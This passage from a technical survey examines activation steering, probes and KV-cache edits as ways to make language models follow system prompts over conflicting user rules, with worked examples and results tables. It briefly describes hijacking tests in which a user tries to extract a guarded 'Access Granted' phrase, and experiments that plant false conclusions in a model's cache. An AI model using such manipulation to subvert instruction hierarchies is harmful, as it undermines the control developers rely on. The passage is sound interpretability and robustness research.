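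$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D} \big[a(p, c^+) - a(p, c^-)\big]$$

Here *p* is the question, $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the two answers, and *a* is the residual vector at a chosen layer. The researchers added a multiple of *v* at every position after the prompt. They tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Large multiples of *v* made the text worse.

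These vectors represent behaviours, but not which instruction takes priority. In the larger model, adding a vector for survival instinct raised the average probability of answers showing that instinct by about the same amount whether the system prompt encouraged such answers (from 0.52 to 0.78) or discouraged them (from 0.26 to 0.54).

An average difference also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by drawing about 90% of the examples from a single topic. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that topic (1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles), and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The paper's method, which keeps only the directions along which the target examples vary more than the others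 do, scored 0.543 on the same skewed data. Instruction conflicts carry a similar risk, because if the model follows the system prompt mainly in conflicts over list formats, a direction meant to represent following the system prompt may largely represent lists.

### Directions from probes

A linear probe also defines a direction, the one along which its prediction changes fastest. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared three ways of finding a direction. Let $\mu_+$ be the average residual vector when the model followed the system and $\mu_-$ the average when it followed the user, and let Σ describe how the entries vary within each group. The difference of means and the mass-mean direction are

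$$\theta_{\text{diff}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \theta_{\text{mass}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The remaining method, logistic regression, adjusts a set of weights until they predict the outcome as well as possible.

The difference of means and the mass-mean direction can be very different. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by 10 in one entry, which has a variance of 1,000, and by 1 in a second entry, which has a variance of 1. The difference of means is (10, 1), almost entirely along the first entry. Dividing each entry by its variance gives a mass-mean direction of (0.01, 1), almost entirely along the second. The cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.11. The second entry separates the groups better, but because it normally varies so little, a large push along it would take the model far outside its normal range of values.

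### Strength, layer and position

Once a direction *v* has been scaled to length one, there are two common ways to apply it:

$$\text{additive: } h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad \text{projection: } h' = h + (T - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Additive steering moves every residual vector by the same amount. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises this because the shift doesn't depend on how much of the behaviour is already present. If the residual vectors for two prompts have components of 3 and −1 along *v*, adding 5 takes them to 8 and 4, while projection with a target of *T* = 5 takes both to 5.

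The added vector can affect the next word's score directly, but it also changes what later layers compute. Suppose that adding it at the last prompt position changes the toy head's query so that each token of the system rule scores 2 points higher. This multiplies the rule's weight by about 7.4 before renormalisation, and the total rises from −1.15 to +0.10 although no value vector changes. So activation steering can work by redirecting attention. *Don't Lose Focus*, by Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, argues that such redirection is also a main reason steering harms reasoning, because it draws attention away from tokens the model needs.

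The layer where the direction is added has to be late enough for the relevant state to have formed and early enough for later layers to act on it. In Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, Panickssery and colleagues saw refusals separate from other answers quite suddenly at layer 10.

It may be enough to steer very few positions. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared steering throughout the answer with steering only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four, in two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The short versions often kept much of the effect, even on the format of a final answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning. Strength can partly make up for duration. If attention weights stay fixed, steering at one position *j* has the same effect on a head as steering with strength *λ* at a set of positions *S* when its strength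 is

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where *a* is the attention each position receives. With four equally attended positions, *β* is 4*λ*. Zhu and Zhu don't know how the effect lasts. The push may leave a lasting change in the model's internal state, or it may change the first few words, which then guide the rest.

### An early signal and a vector that ignored rank

At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Zeng used a probe on the activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would follow the higher-ranked of two conflicting rules, the lower-ranked one or neither. Accuracy rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off around layer 10 of 32. Zeng concludes that the model resolves the conflict early.

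The probes scored above 0.89 in every setting, where the score is the chance that a probe rates a correct label above an incorrect one, pooled over all three labels. If the model followed the user in 85% of prompts, the system in 7% and neither in 8%, a classifier that ignored the activations and always predicted those three frequencies would also score about 0.89, so the high scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The rise in score from layer to layer is better evidence, because that classifier would score the same at every layer.

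Zeng also trained probes on conflicts between sources of different status, such as a CEO and an intern, or a majority and a minority. The directions for these conflicts resembled one another but were nearly at right angles to the direction for conflicts between system and user. The model may therefore have no general representation of "the higher-ranked source wins".

Zeng tried to steer the model using activations from conflicts between a majority and a minority, which it resolved more reliably than system-user conflicts. Zeng took the average activation on the majority-minority prompts, subtracted the average on system-user prompts, and added the difference to the output of the layer-12 MLP. In one test, the system prompt required fewer than five words and the user required at least 30. Stronger steering shortened the answer, as the system prompt required. When Zeng swapped the two rules,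 the vector still shortened the answer, moving it towards the user's rule. In another pair of tests, one rule required the word "like" at least ten times and the other required it fewer than twice. With strong steering, the model used the word 20 times when the system prompt required at least ten uses and 339 times when it required fewer than two.

Zeng describes the vector as increasing instruction following regardless of role. The examples could also be explained by damage to the text, if adding the vector at high strength makes answers short or repetitive. At the highest strength shown for the word-count test, the answer was "I is a fascinating city known at the West." A random vector of the same magnitude also shortened answers in the original arrangement, though not in the swapped one. The experiment has too few case studies to separate these explanations, but it gives no evidence of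 a vector that favours the system prompt.

### Reading the outcome

Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran a stricter test on the same model, using their 41-conflict benchmark. They balanced the data so that the model followed the system prompt half the time, and compared the probes with a classifier that was given no activations, only which conflict the prompt contained, which rule was in the system prompt, and how forcefully each side was worded.

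| Method | Balanced accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the prompt, no activations | 0.80 | none |
| Difference of means | 0.81 | 14 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 20 |
| Mass-mean | 0.97 | 26 |

The description alone does well because some rules nearly always win and others nearly always lose. The best probe does 17 points better than the description, while the difference of means does almost no better. When the researchers shuffled the outcomes, the probe's accuracy fell to about 0.5, so it had not simply fitted noise.

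The three directions differ widely. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine similarity was 0.022 between the difference of means and the mass-mean direction, 0.069 between the difference of means and the logistic regression direction, and 0.296 between the mass-mean and logistic regression directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012. So a probe can predict the outcome without identifying a unique direction that the model uses to store it.

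The best probes also predicted the outcome in Qwen2.5-7B (0.951, against 0.750 from the description) and gpt-oss-20b (0.930, against 0.770). But these scores came from positions in the answer, at the last generated token in Qwen and the first in gpt-oss. By the end of an answer, a probe can use the text already written to detect which rule the model followed, so these scores are poor evidence of a decision made before the answer.

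Other checks on the same two models are evidence against a general signal. Probes trained and tested at the end of the system prompt remained accurate even though the model had not yet read the user's conflicting rule, so they must have relied on which rule the system prompt contained and how it was worded. Probes trained on one category of rule also transferred poorly to others. On Qwen, they averaged 0.50 on other categories, which is chance, compared with 0.68 on their own. On gpt-oss, the averages were 0.56 and 0.65.

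### Moving the outcome

For steering, Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. With each rule taking its turn in the system prompt, this made eight cells of 96 prompts each. The best vector was the average of four logistic-regression directions at layer 12, one from each conflict:

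$$\bar\theta = \frac{\tfrac14\sum_{c=1}^{4}\theta^{(c)}}{\left\lVert \tfrac14\sum_{c=1}^{4}\theta^{(c)}\right\rVert}$$

Adding seven times this vector raised system compliance in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.132 to 0.530, and projection steering raised it to 0.522. The mass-mean direction separated the outcomes best at that layer, but steering with it raised compliance only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

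This contrast is the clearest evidence that a good probe can be a poor steering vector. The variance example may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it, because logistic regression also favours low-variance entries. The researchers also trained a single logistic-regression probe on all the conflicts together. It pointed in nearly the same direction as the average of the four but steered less well. They attribute the weaker steering to the conflicts with the largest internal differences, which dominated the probe's weights. They didn't report steering with the difference of means, which is the usual choice in other work.

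Averaging the four directions appears to increase compliance. At a strength of 5, the separate directions gave compliance between 0.11 and 0.26, while their average gave 0.395. Averaging may cancel what is specific to each conflict and leave a shared component.

All these figures depend on a coherence filter. A program that checks for one rule can pass text that is otherwise useless, and one setting scored 0.276 even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. The researchers therefore labelled each output for quality and counted compliance only among the coherent ones:

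$$\text{genuine compliance} = \frac{\text{coherent outputs that follow the system}}{\text{coherent outputs}}$$

Filtering out broken text stops it from counting as success, but doesn't penalise steering for producing it. If steering broke 60 of 100 answers and 20 of the remaining 40 followed the system prompt, the score would be 50%, although only 20 of the 100 answers were coherent and followed the prompt. The reported scores suggest a similar problem. Six of the eight cells scored above 0.65, including four at 0.67, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.97, so the plain average would be at least 0.59 even if the other two scored zero. The pooled score is lower, at 0.530, which suggests that the filter removed more answers from the cells where steering worked.

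In the two remaining cells, the model still almost never followed the system prompt. In one of them, the system asked for JSON and the user for plain text. With those rules swapped, steering made the model follow the system 85% of the time. The other cell was in the tense conflict, where the figure with the rules swapped was 95%. A vector that simply favoured plain text and one tense would produce this pattern. In the other two conflicts, however, steering made the model follow the system more often whichever way the rules were assigned. A preference for one format can't explain that, so the vector seems to combine some information about the instructions' rank with preferences about content.

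Some of the successes were also doubtful. The tense checker counted past-tense verbs and treated their absence as present tense. It therefore passed a future-tense answer to a request for money-saving tips, even though the answer was that no savings were possible. Another answer began with "Hello" as required, but then the model wrote that it couldn't engage in conversation.

The evidence comes from one model and four conflicts, and the researchers built the vector from probes for those same four conflicts. They haven't shown that it enforces a rule it wasn't built from, which is what a developer would need. The poor transfer between categories in the other two models makes it uncertain whether the vector would do so.

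### Why one constant vector imitates a prompt poorly

Even a good direction may fail because a written instruction doesn't push every token equally. Zhu and Zhu's analysis of a single attention head shows part of the difficulty. Suppose an instruction of one token, *p*, receives unnormalised attention $a_p$ and has value $v_p$. Steering an existing token *t* could reproduce its effect if the token's new attention and value were

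$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

Adding a suitable vector to one token would give it the same effect as two tokens. Such a vector provably exists under certain conditions, chiefly that it can change the token's key without changing its value. But the effects match exactly only for certain queries, because $a_t$ and $a_p$ change at different rates as the query changes. Longer instructions leave fewer such queries, and in OLMo 3 7B the error tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens.

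Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how an instruction in the prompt changes the residual stream. They ran a model on the same response with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of residual vectors from the other. In Llama-3.2-3B and other models, the difference was large at some tokens, such as sentence boundaries and points where the answer could have gone another way, and close to zero at many others. A constant vector strong enough for the tokens with large differences therefore also disturbs the tokens that the instruction barely changes.

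Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps a single direction *z* in each steered layer but computes a separate strength for each token from its residual vector *h*:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\; z$$

A token for which $w \cdot h + b$ is −0.4 gets no push, while one at 1.5 gets a push of 1.5*α*. Training adjusts *w*, *b* and *z* either to reproduce the activations that a prompt causes or to make the answers the model gives with that prompt more likely. The training data are mainly cases in which the prompt worked, so PSR could in principle do better than the prompt it imitates.

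On instructions about format and language, Heyman and Vandeputte gave the model no written instruction and checked whether steering alone could replace it. These are the percentages of instructions followed when training aimed at the prompted answers:

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
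| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

A constant vector in one layer had almost no effect on three of the four models. Its strength was not tuned, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but PSR was tested the same way. Constant vectors in all layers did much better, probably because the model can redistribute their effect in its later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte found signs of this in the activations, which became more similar to those produced by a prompt after the steered layer.

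PSR did best on personality traits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the all-layer version scored 96.4 for expressing the trait, compared with 95.7 for a prompt, and its answers were as coherent as prompted ones. It was weaker on complex instructions. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the gap between PSR's activations and the prompt's, which suggests that one direction per layer can't reproduce the prompt's whole effect. Some instructions also contain details that a single vector can't specify. For example, a vector trained for "use several sections" can't indicate whether the user wants two or three.

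A real system prompt often combines many rules with details of this kind. Heyman and Vandeputte acknowledge in the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM* that their method handles single instructions, not full system prompts. They also did not test conflicts between a system prompt and a user. Adding PSR to a written instruction usually improved compliance further, with some loss of coherence, so the method may be more useful as a supplement to the system prompt than as a replacement.

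### Steered states in the cache

The disturbance from additive steering can also grow with every turn of a conversation, even at constant steering strength. Steered tokens leave altered keys and values in the cache. If the application keeps the cache for the next turn, new tokens attend to these altered entries and also receive the vector themselves, so their own cached entries reflect both effects.

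*Improving Activation Steering*, the project page for the paper *Prompt–Activation Duality* (2026), calls this KV-cache contamination. In persona experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steered responses became less coherent as the conversation went on, even where steering had worked well in a single turn. Prompting alone gave stable control under the same conditions, so conversation length can't fully explain the decline.

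Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering (GCAD) measures what a system prompt contributes to the output of self-attention and adds that signal at the same point in the network, with a gate that sets the amount for each token. These additions are smaller than an ordinary steering vector and enter where a system prompt's contribution normally would, so later layers can process them as usual. GCAD reduced the average loss of coherence over the conversation from 18.6 points to 1.9. At the tenth turn, the model expressed the intended trait 93.1% of the time, compared with 78.0% under standard steering.

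The researchers attribute the decline to where the vector enters, but the vector's quality may also matter. Xenos and colleagues filtered out variation unrelated to the target, then added a single vector to the residual stream at one layer. Their combined score for expression and fluency stayed at 80% over 20 turns, while other steering methods drifted. Steering only the last prompt token, as Zhu and Zhu did, would also leave fewer altered entries in the cache, though they didn't test it over several turns.

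GCAD may also have trouble when the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions, a case the persona experiments didn't include. Its signal comes from the system prompt's contribution to attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, that contribution usually isn't strong enough to override the user, so a faithful copy might also fail unless the program strengthened it.

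## The case that the instruction's effect is stored on later tokens

V-Steer and the attention-steering methods act on the tokens that spell out a rule, but those tokens may matter little by the time the model answers. During prefill, every later position can attend to the rule, so the model may compute what the rule implies and store the result in the keys and values of later tokens. The first word of the answer would then depend mostly on that stored result, and editing the rule's own keys and values afterward would have little effect.

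*Models Take Notes at Prefill* argues that an instruction's effect is stored on later tokens. Bojie Li began with a practical problem in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. An agent's instructions can run to thousands of tokens, so the application keeps their cached keys and values from one turn to the next. If one detail changes, such as the status of an order, the keys and values of every later token are out of date, because those tokens attended to the old detail. Recomputing them all is slow, while updating only the entries for the changed detail takes almost no compute. But when Li tried the smaller update, the model kept acting on the old detail.

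### Four versions of the cache

Suppose a shop's policy lets an agent cancel an order only if its status is pending. The prompt gives the status as pending, so the agent should cancel on request. The status then changes to shipped, and the agent should refuse. Bojie Li calls the changeable detail a field and compares four caches:

| Cache | Entries for the status | Entries for everything after it |
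|---|---|---|
| Stale | Pending | Computed with "pending" |
| Field-only | Shipped | Computed with "pending" |
| Full-downstream | Shipped | Recomputed with "shipped" |
| Oracle | Shipped | From a fresh prefill of the new prompt |

The measure is how much of the change from stale to oracle an edited cache reproduces. If *m* is the strength of the model's preference for refusing over cancelling, then

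$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{oracle}} - m_{\text{stale}}}$$

If the preference is −4 with the stale cache and +4 with the oracle, an edit that moves it to −3.9 has a recovery of about 0.01.

The field-only cache recovered −0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.005 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.137 on Mistral-7B, while the full-downstream cache recovered 1.0. The full recovery is expected because nothing before the status changes, so recomputing the status and everything after it should give the same cache as a fresh prefill. The low recovery from the field alone is more informative, since the models hardly used the new status even though it was in the cache.

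In the version of the prompt that Bojie Li prints in full, the field is the customer's role, which changes from verified administrator to suspended user and takes up two of about 958 tokens. The rule about roles comes next, followed by thirty irrelevant rules, a list of tools and the conversation. The model can therefore work out what to do as soon as it reads the rule, and store that conclusion hundreds of tokens before it has to act.

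The field's own entries mattered more in other cases. When the model only had to look up a value and repeat it almost word for word, the field-only edit recovered 0.25 to 0.63. On Llama-3.1-70B, it recovered 0.55 of a decision that depended on a stored fact about the user. Bojie Li counts the 70B result as the same effect because recovery rose to 0.94 when the model also recomputed the later tokens. But 0.55 is far above the paper's headline figure, which is that the field's own entries drive less than 1% of the decision.

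### What the later tokens contain

Bojie Li copied the entries of one later position at a time from the other version of the prompt and ranked the positions by their effect on the decision. Copying the top eight together recovered most of the decision, while copying eight random later positions recovered much less. Many of the highest-ranked tokens were punctuation at the end of a rule or part of the instruction just before the answer.

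A separate experiment tested whether these tokens hold a conclusion or just a copy of the field. It left the customer's role field unchanged but changed one word in the rule, so that the rule barred administrators instead of suspended users. This changed the correct action. Copying the entries of the changed word had no effect, but copying the entries of all the tokens after it changed the decision completely.

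| Model | Changed rule word only | All later tokens | Top eight | Random eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.007 | 1.004 | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.007 | 1.009 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.007 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

The comparison between the top eight positions and a random eight somewhat favors the claim. The top eight have an advantage because they were chosen for their individual effects, while eight random positions in the long prompt mostly fall on irrelevant rules and tool descriptions. On Gemma and Mistral, which were tested on a shorter cancel-or-deny task, eight random positions recovered about half of the decision, so the stored result seems to be spread more widely in those tests.

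The experiment with the changed rule word shows that the later tokens do more than repeat the field. They could still hold only a copy of the changed word, and the model could compare it with the customer's role when it answers. Another experiment in the paper makes this less likely. It combined both roles with both versions of the rule, so that neither alone determined the correct action, and tested for a direction in the residual stream that separated the two conclusions. Transferring the component along that direction at a single later token moved Llama-3.1-8B 22 to 23% of the way to the other decision, compared with 1% for a random direction. The effect was smaller on Gemma (10%) and Mistral (7%), and close to zero on Qwen3-8B. This is causal evidence that some models store a conclusion, though one direction at one token carries only part of it.

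Bojie Li also planted false conclusions by replacing the later tokens' cache entries with those from a prompt with the opposite outcome, leaving the field and everything before it intact. All five models followed the planted entries, with recoveries from 0.98 to 1.02, even though the field in the same cache still called for the original action.

The conclusion also seems to form well before the model uses it. In the two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B, a probe could read the conclusion from a later token about a third of the way through the layers. At the answer position, the model's preference settled only about three quarters of the way through. Late attention heads carry the information from the later token to the answer position. Changing the output of the twelve most influential heads at the answer position recovered 0.72 to 0.82 of the decision in four models, while changing twelve random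 heads recovered almost nothing.

### Why reasoning makes the small edit work

In those experiments, the model had to name its action immediately. When Qwen3-8B could write out its reasoning first, the field-only edit went from never changing the decision to always changing it.

A model that reasons before deciding can read the edited field again. As it writes out the customer's role, it attends to the updated entries and copies the new value into its reasoning. It can then reapply the rule and draw on that reasoning for its final decision, instead of the old conclusion in the prompt. Bojie Li gives one recorded case in which the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning after the field-only edit and 249 after a fresh prefill, so much of the work the edit saved during prefill was done during reasoning.

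Not every model rereads the field reliably. On Llama-3.1-8B, even with reasoning, adding a written correction worked better than editing only the field. In tests with stored facts about a user, editing only the field produced the right decision 92% of the time on Qwen3-1.7B and every time on Qwen3-14B.

This might partly explain why turning on reasoning helped the untrained models that Zheng and colleagues tested on conflicts between system and user. A model that restates the system prompt's rule while reasoning has a copy of it close to the answer. This is only a guess, because Zheng and colleagues didn't look inside their models.

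### Written corrections and weight edits

Without reasoning, one reliable repair was to leave the old cache alone and add a line near the end of the prompt. The line says that the field has changed, that the new value overrides any earlier one, and that the model should apply it. Moving every changeable detail to the end of the prompt was cheaper and just as reliable, but the developer then has to rewrite the prompt and know in advance which details will change. Bojie Li compared the options on eight decisions with Qwen3-8B:

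| Method | Probability of the correct action | Share of prompt computed again (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the stale cache | 0.00 | 0 |
| Update the field only | 0.00 | 0.6 |
| Move changeable details to the end of the prompt | 1.00 | 5.2 |
| Add a correction | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| Update the field and add a correction | 1.00 | 12.6 |
| Recompute the whole prompt | 1.00 | 100 |

The wording mattered little as long as the line gave the new value. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the safe action from about 1.0 to 0.81.

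A correction is ordinary prompt text, so its success doesn't show that the earlier stored conclusion has changed. The model may give more weight to a clear, recent statement. A correction also can't enforce the instruction hierarchy by itself, because a user can type the same kind of line, and the models that most often ignore their system prompt would probably follow the user's line.

Changing the model's weights also reversed the decision, but for every customer at once. Bojie Li tried LoRA and ROME, a method that rewrites a single association in an MLP's weights, on Llama-3.1-8B. After either edit, the model wrongly refused to cancel any of the eight other pending orders and changed its answers on five of ten unrelated decisions. The written correction affected only its own conversation and took 0.11 seconds, while each weight edit took more than 3 seconds. The comparison suits details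 that differ between customers. A developer who wants the same rule in every conversation would object less to a global change, but the damage to unrelated decisions would still be a problem.

### Neutral entries in place of the prompt

If the model has extracted what it needs from an instruction, some of the prompt's cache entries should be replaceable. Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache* on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They replaced the whole prompt's keys and values from a chosen layer upwards, then let the model continue. In one version, they set the keys and values to zero. In another, they took them from a neutral prompt of the same length, which kept the chat template but replaced the user's text with the letter "a" repeated.

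Qwen3-4B solved 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems with its normal cache. It still solved 88% with neutral cache entries in the last six layers from the start of the answer, but 48% with zeros in those layers and 1% with zeros in the last nine. The pattern was the same for the other models and on two sets of coding problems.

The model probably failed with zeros because its attention no longer worked normally. A zero key scores zero with every query, so its token still takes a share of attention but passes on nothing. Models also tend to put spare attention on the first few tokens of a prompt, and zeroing changes those tokens too. The damage doesn't mean that the upper layers needed the prompt's content, since the neutral entries also lacked it.

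The content of the entries still mattered in lower layers. With neutral entries in the last nine layers, Qwen3-4B wrote a coherent answer to a question about a 30% discount but calculated a 10% discount. In another example, the prompt asked for a list sorted with merge sort. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues let the model write 15 tokens, then put neutral entries in every layer from 12 up. The program still sorted correctly, but it used Python's built-in function. The instruction the model lost, to use merge sort, is the part of the prompt most like a system-prompt rule.

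These replacements covered the entire prompt, including any later tokens that stored conclusions. They therefore show at which layers the model still uses the prompt, but not whether it uses an instruction's own tokens or later ones.

Evidence from long reasoning has the same limitation. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that delete cache entries to save memory. One of these, SnapKV, keeps the entries for the first few tokens and selects the others by how much attention they have recently received. Protecting the whole prompt raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 70.3% to 82.9% on 500 mathematics problems, and Phi-4-reasoning's from 44.2% to 66.7% on science questions. The models still needed the prompt's entries far into their reasoning, even though reasoning tends to repeat the facts in use. But a model that worked out everything it needed during prefill could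 also depend on those entries, because the prompt's later tokens would hold its conclusions.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) tests a value's own tokens more directly. In four models, the researchers zeroed the attention keys, the attention values or both at the tokens of an old value in the prompt, and compared the effect with zeroing an unrelated span of the same size. For every component zeroed, the difference between the two effects depended on whether later text had confirmed or replaced the old value, so the old value's own entries still had some influence. But only one edit, zeroing the attention values in Qwen3-8B, met the researchers' criteria for preserving other answers. The questions were about the value itself, so they are closer to the lookup task, where the field-only edit recovered 0.25 to 0.63, than to the order decision.

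### The apparent conflict with V-Steer

V-Steer also edits an instruction's own entries after prefill, yet it made Llama-3.1-8B follow its system prompt in most of the *Control Illusion* conflicts. That result would be unlikely if a rule's own tokens drove less than 1% of the outcome. The explanations below are inferences from how the experiments differ, and neither paper tests them.

The model may attend to a formatting rule repeatedly, because a rule about language or capitals applies to every word. An order decision is a single action that the model can determine in advance. With each new word, the model can attend to the edited entries again, much as it can during written reasoning. In the merge-sort example, the model still relied on the prompt for that instruction after 15 tokens, which fits this explanation.

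But repeated reading can't be the whole explanation. If the first word is "Je", the text already written pushes the rest of the answer towards French, so the edit has to work early. Zeng and colleagues plot an example in which V-Steer changes the probabilities of the first word when the system prompt asks for technical language and the user asks for simple language. V-Steer also helped with a rule that resembles the order policy. It helped Llama-3.1-8B a great deal on the IHEval hijacking tests, where one system prompt tells the model to write "Access Granted" only if the user enters a secret code, and the user then tries to get those words without it.

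On *Control Illusion*, V-Steer's exact spans were only about 5 to 20 tokens long and worked as well as whole messages on the short prompts. Another possible explanation for V-Steer's effect is that these spans include tokens that store conclusions, but this would be more natural if the method needed to edit whole messages.

However, even a short span can include stored conclusions. Unlike the field in the order experiment, which means little without a rule elsewhere in the prompt, the instruction "Your entire response should be in English, no other language is allowed" is complete in itself, so its last few tokens can already carry a summary of the whole sentence. V-Steer edits the instruction and that summary together. The user's conflicting rule comes later, so its tokens can also attend to the system's rule and may hold some result of comparing the two.

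In one test, Zeng and colleagues boosted the whole system message and left the user's message unchanged, and Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose from 6.8% to 42.5%. Tokens in the system message can't attend to anything the user writes later, so they can't store a decision about the conflict between the two rules. The gain must have come from the system message's rule itself or from something the model worked out from the system message alone. The conflict was therefore not fully resolved on later tokens by the end of prefill.

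The prompts also differ in how many later tokens could store conclusions. In the short *Control Illusion* prompts, the user's rule comes at the end of the message, so only the template markers come after both rules. In the order experiments, hundreds of tokens follow the field.

Finally, V-Steer scales entries, whereas the field-only edit replaces them. A replaced field has its normal strength and has to compete with later tokens that still support the old value. A scaled rule contributes 3.5 times as much as usual. But this doesn't help much if the rule's own share is tiny. If its own tokens provide a fraction *s* of its total contribution and the later tokens stay the same, scaling multiplies the total by

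$$(1-s) + 3.5s = 1 + 2.5s$$

The total rises by only 2.5% when *s* = 0.01, but by 75% when *s* = 0.3. So scaling can explain V-Steer's large gains only if later layers greatly amplify a small change, or if a formatting rule's own tokens matter much more than an order's status does.

The second condition seems more likely. A model can use "answer in English" directly, but it has to combine "shipped" with a policy before it can act, and *Models Take Notes at Prefill* found the combined result on later tokens. The lookup results also support this. Later positions matter too, since Belitsky and colleagues changed how a model wrote its answer by editing the last tokens of the prompt.

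### An experiment that could decide

Llama-3.1-8B would suit a direct test because both papers studied it. The system prompt would always ask for English, while the user would ask for French in one version and English in the other. Changing the system prompt's rule instead would be less useful because this model usually follows the user whatever the system prompt asks for. The oracle would then barely differ from the stale cache, leaving almost nothing to recover.

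A researcher would start from the version that asks for French and replace cached entries with those from the English version for only the user's rule, only the tokens after it, or both. The rule would come first in the user's message in half the prompts and last in the other half, to vary how many later tokens could store its effect. The researcher would also run the order-status task to check that the method reproduces the near-zero result. Replacing entries for unrelated spans of the same length would show how much disturbance any edit causes.

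The explanations predict different results:

- If the model keeps rereading the rule, replacing the rule's entries should have little effect on the first word but a growing effect on later ones. Restoring the original entries after the first sentence should then pull the text back towards French.
- If the end of the rule holds a summary, replacing only its last few tokens should do most of what replacing the whole rule does.
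- If scaling is the reason V-Steer works, multiplying the French rule's values by 0.25 should change the answer even where replacing the same values in the same heads does not.

If replacing the rule's own entries almost completely changes the answer's first word, even when many tokens separate the rule from the answer, the later-token account doesn't apply to rules of this kind. If that replacement has almost no effect but replacing the later tokens' entries changes the answer, V-Steer must work by amplifying a small remaining influence, and a method that edits the later tokens' entries should need a much weaker intervention.

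## How to tell which intervention caused a change

V-Steer makes Llama-3.1-8B follow its system prompt by editing cached values, but, as the toy head showed, that doesn't mean the values caused the original failure, and it doesn't mean the model holds the rule in the edited heads. An edit at one point changes many other quantities before it affects the output, and an edit somewhere else might have worked just as well. To find out how an edit works, a researcher has to block some of its routes to the output and compare it with other edits that should fail if the proposed explanation is right.

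### One edit changes many quantities

An intervention at one point also changes the activations at later points. For example, steering an attention head changes the output it adds to the residual stream, which changes the queries, keys and values in every later layer, as adding a vector to the stream would.

A value edit can work partly by shifting attention. It leaves the edited head's attention weights unchanged, but it changes what that head adds to the residual stream, so heads in later layers compute different queries. Suppose V-Steer edits values only in layer 10, and the toy head is in layer 20. If the toy head's new query raises the attention score of each token in the system rule by one, the rule's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.125 and the head's total from −1.15 to −0.74.

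Because V-Steer edits the cache after prefill, its effects spread only to positions the model computes afterward. The same edit made during prefill would also change the representations of later prompt tokens, including any that store conclusions.

When a researcher says "the value edit worked", we know what they changed, but not whether the change reached the output directly, through later attention or through later MLPs.

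### Freezing one route at a time

Activation patching can separate the routes if it copies one kind of quantity and holds the others fixed. For attention weights, the procedure is:

1. Run the model without the edit and store every head's attention weights.
2. Run it with the edit on the same text and store them again.
3. Repeat the edited run, but overwrite the attention weights with those from step 1. Any effect that disappears depended on the change in attention.
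4. Repeat the unedited run, but overwrite the weights with those from step 2. Any effect that appears is one that the change in attention can produce alone.

The same steps work for values or MLP outputs. Suppose an early edit changes the toy head's weights and values. For the system rule, the weight goes from 0.05 to 0.20 and the value from +4 to +6. For the user's request, the weight goes from 0.45 to 0.30 and the value from −3 to −2.

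| Attention weights | Values | System rule | User request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Unedited | +0.20 | −1.35 | −1.15 |
| Edited | Unedited | +0.80 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| Unedited | Edited | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| Edited | Edited | +1.20 | −0.60 | +0.60 |

The full edit raises the total by 1.75. Copying only the new attention weights into the unedited run raises it by 1.05, or 60% of the full effect. Freezing the attention weights in the edited run lowers the total by 1.20, or 69%. The two percentages differ because weights and values multiply, so there is no single correct share to credit to attention, and a study should report both.

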